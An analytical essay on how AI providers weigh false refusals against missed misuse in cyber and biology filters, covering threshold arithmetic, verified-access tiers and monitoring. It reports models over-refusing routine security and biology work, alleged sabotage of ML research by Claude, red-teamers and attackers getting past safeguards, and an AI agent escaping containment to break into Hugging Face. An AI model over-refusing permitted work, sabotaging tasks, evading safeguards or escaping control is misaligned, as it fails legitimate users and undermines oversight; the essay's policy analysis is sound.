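Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new filter also blocked routine coding by mistake more often. According to the company, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve"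 the model.

### What a public miss does to a company's incentives

The threshold rule concerns losses to everyone, but a company also responds to its own losses. The miss in June left Anthropic without its best model for almost three weeks while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan describes the controls as an existential threat to the company. The new filter's mistakes harmed it much less. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports that users complained on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters blocked many software development tasks, but these complaints did not lead officials to give Anthropic a 90-minute deadline, as the miss had.

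If a company's loss from a miss grows tenfold and its loss from a mistaken block stays the same, the threshold that suits the company drops to about a tenth. It will then block more than the danger to the public justifies. Something like this seems to have happened in June. If Anthropic's tests were right, the new filter prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have got the same results from a weaker model. Programmers put up with more false positives mainly so that Anthropic could offer the model again.

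One episode cannot establish a general rule, and this one had other possible causes. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the controls to concerns about Chinese access, and Nolan describes an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the administration over a Pentagon contract. False positives also have consequences for the provider. Anthropic withdrew its hidden safeguard on AI development about a day after researchers objected, and blocked users can switch to another provider. But that pressure comes from many separate customers, most of whom lose only a little, while one harmful request that the filter misses can lead to a government order that shuts the product down.

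Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a severity scale for jailbreaks that would help governments respond proportionately. The draft has five levels, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level regardless of the other factors. Such a scale might have led to a calmer response in June. However, it covers only what filters fail to block, so it would not record a false positive such as a company blocking a vaccine laboratory for a month.

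### Can a large enough loss justify any block?

As *L* grows, the threshold *C* / (*C* + *L*) shrinks towards zero, so anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify blocking almost anything. If a miss did a billion times as much harm as a mistaken block, the filter should block any question with at least a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful, which includes almost every question about biology or computers.

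The usual reply is that *L* should include only the harm that the filter actually prevents. Let *H* be the harm from a successful attack, *q*₁ the attacker's chance of success with the model's answer, and *q*₀ the chance without it. Then

*L* = *H*(*q*₁ − *q*₀).

Suppose *H* is 100 million times *C*. If the answer raises the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.01%, *L* is 10,000 times *C*, as in the earlier example. If the answer is in every textbook, *q*₁ equals *q*₀, so *L* is zero and the filter should never block the question, however terrible the attack would be.

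Anthropic uses the same reasoning in its draft scale for jailbreaks. It gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak gets the lowest level.

Fallback reduces *L* further, because when Opus 4.8 answers a request that Fable 5's filter blocked, the block prevents only the harm that Fable 5 could have added beyond Opus's answer. In an outside test, Fable 5's filters blocked an exam question about giraffes, but blocking it prevented no harm. Anthropic could defend that block only as a side effect of a filter that did not yet distinguish such questions from dangerous ones.

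Supporters of wide filters can answer that *q*₁ − *q*₀ is very hard to measure. An attacker may ask hundreds of questions, and small improvements in each answer can add up. When *H* is huge, even a tiny difference matters. In the example above, an answer that raised the attacker's chance of success by one in a million would still make *L* 100 times *C*, and no realistic experiment could detect a change that small. So the reply rules out blocking what is freely available elsewhere, but it does not settle what to do about new abilities whose danger nobody has measured. *C* is also uncertain, since it is just as hard to measure how much a slightly better answer would speed up work on a vaccine.

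## The case for blocking only what adds real danger

Critics of broad filters would block a request only if the answer gave a malicious user substantial uplift, meaning help beyond what other available tools already give. They also argue that blocks mainly affect people who obey the rules, because an attacker who is refused tries something else.

### What blocked experts reported

Security professionals began complaining on 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 launched. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics went to Opus 4.8. CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026), which reports his tests, adds that the filter might be flagging anything about cybersecurity without separating harmless requests from malicious ones.

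Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote on X that the Fable model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes her and reports that Matt Suiche, a security veteran, told TechCrunch the words "write secure code" were enough to trigger the safeguards.

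Under the categories Anthropic published in July, secure coding and investigating an intrusion are benign. Lee and Suiche were therefore describing false positives, and Palmiotti mostly was too. Anthropic also wants to remove such errors, so the three complaints don't show that its policy is too broad.

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, challenges Anthropic's deliberate blocking of exploit writing. He explains that getting an AI to exploit a bug can be a key step in confirming that the bug is real and worth fixing. He doubts that anyone can cleanly separate attack from defence, and compares the technique to a hammer, which builders need but which can also be a weapon. His remarks appear in Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA*, a French article on researchers' frustration with Anthropic and OpenAI. In the same article, Chris Thompson, who runs the security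 company RemoteThreat, complains of inconsistent answers and of limits that change almost daily, even in the programmes that relax the filters.

Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes a post by Behnam Neyshabur complaining about the limits on AI development: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reports that some other security experts thought the guardrails might be too weak, and that Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop doubted the need to offer such a model to the public.

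### The April complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

Two months earlier, ordinary programmers had complained about Claude Opus 4.7. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a surge in reported false positives, which users blamed on an updated filter. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported getting a policy error "with every action I take" on an internal software project that had run on Opus 4.6 for weeks without trouble.

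Public complaints are a self-selected sample. People who never trigger a filter have no reason to post, and some who do leave without posting, so the number of posts is almost no evidence of the false positive rate. A few of these reports are still better evidence than the rest. The user with the internal project made a before-and-after comparison on the same work. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, another thread on the forum, someone replying on Cursor's behalf said that the new model's filters were noticeably stricter and that Cursor was seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code" from more than one customer.

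Bolt, an AI coding service, traced one set of Opus 4.7 failures to a formatting bug rather than a safety filter. The bug made the model insert comments about whether code was malicious and sometimes stop working. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi considered the model the best for most purposes but mentioned both outright bugs and "rather strange refusals in places they don't belong". Users who see only that the model stopped can't easily tell whether a bug or a filter caused it.

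The complaints continued after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, with users saying it was blocking reverse engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*.

### Attackers try again

A professional who gets a refusal usually has a deadline and a manager, and may stop using the tool. An attacker can rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking pieces or lie about its purpose. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (July 2026) notes that attackers in recent breaches had persuaded models that they were doing legitimate defensive work. Etay Maor, a vice-president at Cato Networks, told SC Media that safeguards are useful for slowing people down but unlikely to stop attackers with time, resources and motivation.

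This objection changes the threshold rule. Let *d* be the chance that a block stops a harmful attempt for good, so that the attacker doesn't get the answer from the same model on a later try. A block then prevents an expected loss of *pdL* instead of *pL*, and it is worth its cost when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *dL*).

If *L* is 10,000 times *C*, a perfectly effective block (*d* = 1) is worthwhile for any request with more than a 1-in-10,001 chance of being harmful. If nine in ten attackers eventually get through, *d* is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 1 in 1,001. If 99 in 100 get through, *d* is 0.01 and the threshold rises to 1 in 101, which makes the case for a wide filter much weaker.

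The tests of Fable 5 suggest that *d* is fairly high against unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic built an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to complete an offensive task and could rewind the conversation whenever a block stopped it. SC Media reports that the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. If the whole difference came from the filters, *d* would be about 0.9, and the threshold would barely change. Anthropic ran this test itself and described most of the tasks as simple.

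Skilled testers had more success getting past the safeguards. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, put Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8. After five days of work with custom software, it got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, although Anthropic said these safeguards were an earlier version. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the launch version on single questions within a few hours. After about two days, it could get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but it had not completed a long attack. AISI cautioned that these times do not measure how robust the safeguards are.

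Friction has more chances to work when an attack is long. Suppose an attack needs 20 answers, and each try has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter. On average, the attacker will need 400 tries, and 380 of them will trigger the filter. A company that watches accounts as well as single requests has 380 chances to notice. But an attacker who finds a reliable trick avoids nearly all of these blocks and can keep using it until the company finds out, while the professional is blocked every time.

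The objection is most persuasive when applied to the attackers Anthropic says it fears most. Anthropic justified its wide biology filter by pointing to well-resourced groups, which are also the most able to spend five days on a bypass. After outside researchers got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June, the Trump administration reasoned that foreign adversaries could do the same, according to CyberScoop. But easy evasion doesn't by itself favour a narrow filter. The belief that attackers always get through is a reason to have no filter at all. If they get through by making small changes of wording, a wider filter might be better, because a narrow one usually takes less rewording to get round.

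### What other models already provide

Attackers can also switch models. If another tool would give the same answer, the block adds nothing to safety and affects only people who would have used the answer well. For example, Anthropic itself found that weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's June report.

The alternatives that matter most here are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers cannot enforce a filter on somebody else's computer or recall a downloaded copy. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

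AISI gave the model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak encryption, and also had it attack a set of simulated networks. In the best known of these networks, the model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | 32-step network attack |
|---|---|---|
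| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The last entry suggests that the headline range overstates DeepSeek's ability on long attacks, since even a seven-month-old model that was not among the leaders in cybersecurity did better. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. The simulated networks also have no defenders. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, and the testers just asked again. A full run at the network attack cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's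 model, against roughly $85 with the Claude models.

Based on these figures, a critic could argue that a new model's cyber filter should allow anything a leading model could do six months earlier. Anthropic partly agrees, since it classes searches for flaws that other tools can find as low risk. But its safety margin still catches many of those searches, so they disagree less about the principle than about how much uncertain material to block.

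AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the big jumps made in April by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By late July there was some evidence that they had not. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, shortly before Moonshot AI planned to release its weights. The testers gave it 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn each into a working exploit. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the task. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. So in July, blocking a leading American model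 from producing complete exploits still withheld a capability that attackers could not easily download.

Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making its own safeguards look good. But their conclusion is also awkward for Anthropic, which had predicted in early June that rivals might release models of this class with fewer protections within six to twelve months. By the company's own account, one did so in about three.

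The supply of substitutes may not keep growing at that pace. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Tencent and Moonshot had cut the offensive abilities of new models before release, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship. China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. But everyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 still has it, so a capable attacker can now get at least that model's abilities without meeting a filter.

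### What a lead of a few months is worth

A delay can be valuable even if it is certain to end. AISI calls the gap a preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers can exploit a flaw until someone writes a fix and users install it, so the number of discoveries overstates the protection. Even so, if defenders repaired a good part of those flaws before August, the head start prevented attacks that GLM-5.3 would otherwise have made easier.

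This argument is a good reply to anyone who says a capability is not worth guarding because everyone will have it soon. But it supports a filter only while the lead lasts, and only if defenders can use the guarded model during that time. The organisations with early access could use it, but when Lee and Palmiotti tested the public model in June, it would not help them even with routine tasks. Security staff in their position therefore lost part of their time to prepare.

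### Why biology may be different

AISI tested only cybersecurity and says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. Without a comparable measurement in biology, a critic cannot assume that an open model will answer a virologist's question as well as Fable 5.

Anthropic says its strongest models can give guidance in biology and cybersecurity beyond what conventional online sources usually provide, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. In August, the company added that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. Neither claim compares Fable 5 with the best model an attacker could download, so it might be much better than a web search but only slightly better than that model.

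For Fable 5 the comparison is narrower still, because by August its blocked biology requests were going to Claude Opus 5. Judging a block therefore requires knowing how much more Fable 5 would help an attacker than Opus 5 does. The difference could be large on a task such as predicting how a mutation changes a virus.

Substitutes may be scarcer in biology, though the evidence is weak. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would become great enough to do harm, according to Ding and Anderson. His wording suggests that he expects biology to get there later. If he is right, the case for narrowing filters is weaker for virology than for penetration testing, at least for now.

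### Where blocked experts go

Finally, critics argue that experts who are blocked too often move to less guarded tools. The clearest case came in July 2026, when an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology escaped its containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff wanted an AI model to analyse the attack data. Leading American models refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Clement Delangue, its co-founder, wrote afterwards that defenders everywhere needed "more powerful models without restrictions". Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers keep capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage".

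Hugging Face is one company, with unusual expertise in open models. Thompson says that the restrictions are pushing serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM, but he gives no count. Begeek also quotes Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense, who finds the vetted programmes infantilising. But he keeps vulnerability research on local machines mainly so that a sensitive flaw cannot leak from the cloud or end up in a later model's training data, and removing every filter would not bring that work back. GLM-5.2's popularity is weak evidence that filters drive users away, since the model is also cheaper than its American rivals and nearly as good at coding.

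Other users move from one guarded model to another. In its April reply, Cursor advised blocked customers to try GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or an older Claude. In November, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reported that the engineer Pietro Schirano had built "DoNotSabotage", a tool that sends his Claude work to other models. Schirano accuses Claude of sabotaging machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when it serves them, but that it had limited some research skills while training Fable 5.2. If so, no filter was involved, and a more precise one would not have stopped Schirano from switching models.

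The evidence shows that some experts leave, but not how many. Even a modest number of departures could mislead a company about its own filter. Suppose the filter receives 1,000 legitimate requests and 10 malicious ones each month in a guarded field, and blocks 95% of both. If half the professionals leave, the number of legitimate requests it blocks falls from 950 to 475, and the malicious share of all requests rises from about 1% to 2%. The company would see fewer false positives and higher precision, and the threshold rule would give it more reason to keep blocking, even though the filter had not improved.

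Attackers also use less guarded tools. In October, according to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Critics can cite this as proof that attackers don't need Claude or ChatGPT. Defenders of filters can answer that it is better for attackers to have a weaker model than the strongest one, and DeepSeek trails in AISI's tests. The hackers may just as well have chosen DeepSeek for its low price as for its weaker safeguards.

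Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that the guardrails were creating an opening for Chinese competitors but told CNA that "the answer is not simply to remove them". He wanted American companies to replace uniform refusals with controls on who gets which capabilities. OpenAI had already done this for Hugging Face, which it admitted to its trusted access programme after the attack.

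## The case for checking the user as well as the request

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a defender or an attacker, to explain why the company's restrictions have hindered honest work. A filter wide enough to stop attackers also blocks defenders, and a narrower one may help both. Supporters of verified access argue that no filter can tell them apart when the words are the same, so the company has to check who is asking and whether they have permission to do the work.

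### What an identity check adds

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this argument precise. In its odds form,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the user is malicious ÷ chance of the evidence if the user is legitimate).

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who make a given request are malicious, so the odds that any one of them is malicious are 1 to 999. If malicious and legitimate users word the request in the same way, the wording does not change those odds. More training examples would not help a filter tell them apart, because the text contains no information about who is malicious.

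An identity check adds evidence from outside the text of the request. Suppose 100 of 100,000 applicants are malicious, and the check passes 5% of malicious applicants and 90% of legitimate ones. It then admits five malicious users and 89,910 legitimate ones. The odds that an applicant is malicious fall 18-fold, from 1 to 999 before the check to 1 to 17,982, or about 1 in 18,000, for someone who passes.

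The same check turns away 95 malicious applicants and 9,990 legitimate ones. About 99% of the people who fail it are innocent, so a failed check is poor evidence of bad intent.

Both pass rates are assumptions. If the check passed 99% of legitimate applicants instead of 90%, the share of admitted applicants who are malicious would hardly change, at about 1 in 20,000, but the number of professionals wrongly turned away would drop by 90%. If the check passed half of the malicious applicants, perhaps because they had good forged documents, about 1 in 1,800 of those admitted would be malicious. Safety therefore depends mostly on how few impostors get through, so a company can turn away far fewer honest applicants at little risk, provided that it does not also admit more impostors.

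In practice, the text usually gives the filter some evidence of the user's intent. Pasting in somebody else's stolen passwords, for example, is some evidence of malice. If the rest of a conversation is five times as common among legitimate users as among malicious ones, and this evidence is independent of the identity check, the odds that the user is malicious fall from about 1 in 18,000 to about 1 in 90,000. This is a reason to check both the user and the request.

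### What a wrong admission costs

In odds form, the threshold rule is to block a request when the odds of malice are higher than *C* to *L*, where *C* is the harm from a mistaken block and *L* is the harm from allowing a malicious request. If *L* is 10,000 times *C*, the cutoff is 1 to 10,000. The filter should then block the request from an unverified user, whose odds of malice are 1 to 999, and allow it from a verified user, whose odds are 1 to 17,982.

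But *L* is probably higher for verified users. They get more detailed answers and often a stronger model, so an impostor who passes the check can do more harm than one who slips a single request past a public filter. In this example, if *L* rises to more than about 1.8 times its earlier value while *C* stays the same, blocking becomes the better choice again, even for verified users. However, *C* is probably higher too, since a block harms a penetration tester more than the average user, and if *L* and *C* both double, the cutoff stays the same.

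How much more an impostor would gain is hard to measure, but the companies' own tests give some idea. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, of 76.3% for Mythos, which is available only to verified users, and 67.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, the scores were 85.1% and 82.6%. The public version of Opus has its safeguards on, so a verified attacker's advantage over an unverified one is larger than these differences in score.

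In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to some verified customers. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports the company's claim that the model helped to create working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. OpenAI says 588 of these were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that TechCrunch described the 948 more cautiously, as potential issues for which OpenAI had prepared patches. On either account, a single impostor with this model could do a lot of damage. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, says OpenAI started with a small number of approved customers because of this danger.

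Both companies respond to this problem with tiers, where users who want more dangerous help must pass stricter checks. In terms of *L* and *p*, the company demands stronger evidence that the applicant is not malicious as the possible loss rises. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

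### Verified access for security work

Until 6 October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access and covered only the company's Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which also cover Mythos, the version of Anthropic's strongest model that has fewer safeguards.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
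| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, building offensive tools, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

Red Team Access permits the penetration testing and exploit writing that Anthropic blocks for the general public as high-risk dual use. Blocking a request to write an exploit is therefore intended when the user is unverified, but a false positive when the same request comes from an approved Red Team user. Anthropic warns that users in every tier may still get some false positives.

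Much of the trust goes to organisations rather than to the people who type the requests. On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation. On larger Enterprise plans, an administrator chooses who gets it. The two higher tiers are stricter, because the organisation can add only members of the team named in its application. The five impostors in the Bayes example are all applicants, so the example doesn't count dishonest employees who could get access through an honest organisation.

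Verifying a user's identity also doesn't establish that they are authorised to test a particular system. A qualified penetration tester can attack a company that never hired them, and the request may look the same as one for a paying client. The terms of Anthropic's programme address part of this problem. By default, approved organisations may work only on their own code, products and infrastructure, or on independent bug hunting within a programme's rules. They need separate approval to do security work for customers. Anthropic can remove an organisation that breaks these terms, but the terms don't provide the model with information about who owns the system it is attacking.

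OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Verified users could do more cybersecurity work with the ordinary model, and researchers who needed a more permissive one could ask to join an invitation-only group. In April, the company added more tiers, the highest of which gave access to a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Anthropic was then offering Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, so OpenAI relied more than Anthropic did on verification to keep attackers out.

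By May, OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most security work and reserving GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group. The trusted access programme later became part of Daybreak, a wider set of tools for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that when OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers in August, many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

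Daybreak Blue covers authorised defensive work with general-purpose models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* lists this work as finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, using models trained for those tasks. The first of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, can find unknown flaws and link several exploits into one attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. In November, OpenAI opened it to all Red customers. It also gave a limited number of them GPT-6 Cyber and planned to give it to the rest within weeks.

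*Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, an article on the August changes, reports how often different models answered sensitive cybersecurity requests in a test. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them and the Daybreak Blue version about 2%, while the older GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%. Blue made almost no difference to these requests, though it may help much more with the defensive tasks it is meant for. According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch found that some researchers thought Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

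Approved users may still get the standard filter on some requests. According to an OpenAI help page, a Daybreak user in the Codex app turns on reduced refusals for a request with a switch, and a developer who calls GPT-6.1 Terra without the corresponding setting gets the standard safeguards. Anthropic lets administrators limit access to particular workspaces or roles, so an attacker who takes over an account outside them gets only the public version.

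### Verified access for biology

A penetration tester vetted through Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is still subject to the same biology filters as the public. Biologists have to apply to a separate programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which began as a beta in September 2026. It reportedly offers a standard grant for ordinary professional research and another for high-risk work, which a scientist gets for a particular project. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 directs life scientists to the programme but does not describe either grant.

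Approving projects rather than people would make sense in biology, because even a trustworthy virologist may want help with an experiment that few laboratories should do. Project approval would also limit what an impostor could gain, as long as Anthropic can tell when a user strays from the approved project.

Verified scientists could not always get past the filters. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from late August, offered a special plan to principal investigators, the researchers who lead laboratories at universities and non-profit institutions. Once they had proved their position, they could add the rest of their laboratory. But the plan only affected how much they could use Claude, and Fable 5 still blocked professional biology.

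OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, one of several routes it offers life scientists, is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. The models available through the programme can give more detailed answers about dual-use subjects but still block help with weapons or other acute risks. In its description of the programme, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers.

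OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out a more detailed arrangement for vetted organisations to use the company's mainline models. Permitted uses can include vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health, biosafety and supervised teaching, but each organisation may do only the work described in its approved application. Organisations that want OpenAI's most capable biology models must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. So the choice in biology, as in cybersecurity, is partly between a general model with a looser filter and a specialised model that can do more.

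### What replaces the filter

A company that relaxes a filter gives some answers it would previously have blocked. The programmes try to compensate by monitoring what verified users do, making their accounts harder to steal and keeping some blocks in place.

To monitor users after the fact, the company needs a record of what they asked. Anthropic's 30-day retention period applies to Mythos models by default. The Cyber Verification Program also requires that people be able to review conversations an automated system has flagged. Unlike a filter, which has to decide within moments, a reviewer can read the whole conversation and ask the customer about it.

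However, a reviewer may discover an attack only after the model has helped with it. Suppose an impostor needs 20 answers, and monitoring has an independent 10% chance of exposing each request in time to stop the next one. The chance of exposing the impostor by the 20th request is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the impostor needs only one answer, the chance is 10%, and the exposure comes after the model has given that answer. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for a filter against a long network intrusion than against a request for one crucial step in making a pathogen.

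Some customers are exempt from data retention, usually because their information is too sensitive to leave with a supplier. Organisations that already have this exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data, which leaves the company with much less to review. Anthropic is preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated checks on conversations stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

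An identity check covers only the person who applies, so the security requirements are meant to stop someone else from taking over the account later. Defense Access requires users to give a second proof of identity at login and to replace API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it also requires login methods that a fake web page cannot capture and bans long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. OpenAI made hardware security keys, small physical devices used to log in, mandatory for all Daybreak accounts from September.

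OpenAI's biology terms also cover insider threats. They require regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties among privileged staff, and a named person to oversee use of the programme. The customer must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. These duties give an institution a reason to watch its own staff, whose work it usually knows better than OpenAI does.

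Some requests remain off limits to everyone. Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. OpenAI continued to block credential theft, malware deployment and unauthorised attacks on other people's systems when it expanded its programme in May, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

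Some of these rules are easier to enforce than others. An extortion note is usually easy to recognise, but an unauthorised attack on a system can look exactly like an authorised one, which brings back the original problem. OpenAI has tried to deal with this partly through training, and its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. This should help when an honest tester's agent strays onto the wrong network, but it does less against an impostor who lies about the scope at the start.

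### Giving users the result but not the model

A company can also let users benefit from a powerful model without letting them talk to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards something harmful. A user who receives only a security alert or a suggested patch has far less opportunity to do this. This design therefore reduces the harm that a malicious user can do if verification fails to screen them out.

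Anthropic applied the idea in August 2026 to Claude Security, a product that looks for flaws in a customer's code. The customer selects a collection of code and Mythos 5 scans it. For each flaw, the customer gets its type, ratings of its severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. Customers who want to work on a fix interactively do so in Claude Code with the models their organisation can already use, so the scan does not give them direct access to Mythos.

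Other security companies can apply to build similar products under the Cyber Verification Program. One option is a managed service, in which the company's own staff use Claude and give the customer only finished work that they have reviewed. Another is what Anthropic calls a constrained product, which uses Claude in the background for a defensive task. The customer cannot prompt Claude or see its raw output in either case. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt Claude.

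OpenAI's Daybreak programme also lets approved companies, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, build its cybersecurity capabilities into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. This could spread the benefits well beyond the organisations that pass a check. A small hospital with no security researchers could get patches through a supplier it already uses, without applying to an AI company or learning to prompt a model.

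The output can still help an attacker, because a report of where a flaw is and how to fix it also shows where to attack anyone who has not installed the fix. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but much of that code may include open-source software that other organisations also run. The attacker would still have to turn the report into a working exploit, perhaps with a weaker model, so the design makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.

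Hiding the model behind a product also suits some professions much better than others. A hospital wants its software repaired and doesn't need to see an exploit. But a penetration tester has to show that an attack works, and Chris Anley's point about confirming bugs applies to many defenders too. In biology, separating the useful result from the dangerous one may be harder still. In Anthropic's example of the virus's outer shell, the prediction itself is the dangerous part, so hiding the model would not make it safer.

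## What a missed misuse and a blocked expert each cost

People on all sides can accept the threshold rule and still disagree, because they estimate the harm from a missed misuse and from a blocked request differently. Evidence on both harms is limited, and most of it measures something other than a blocked request.

### Weighing blocks by what they cost

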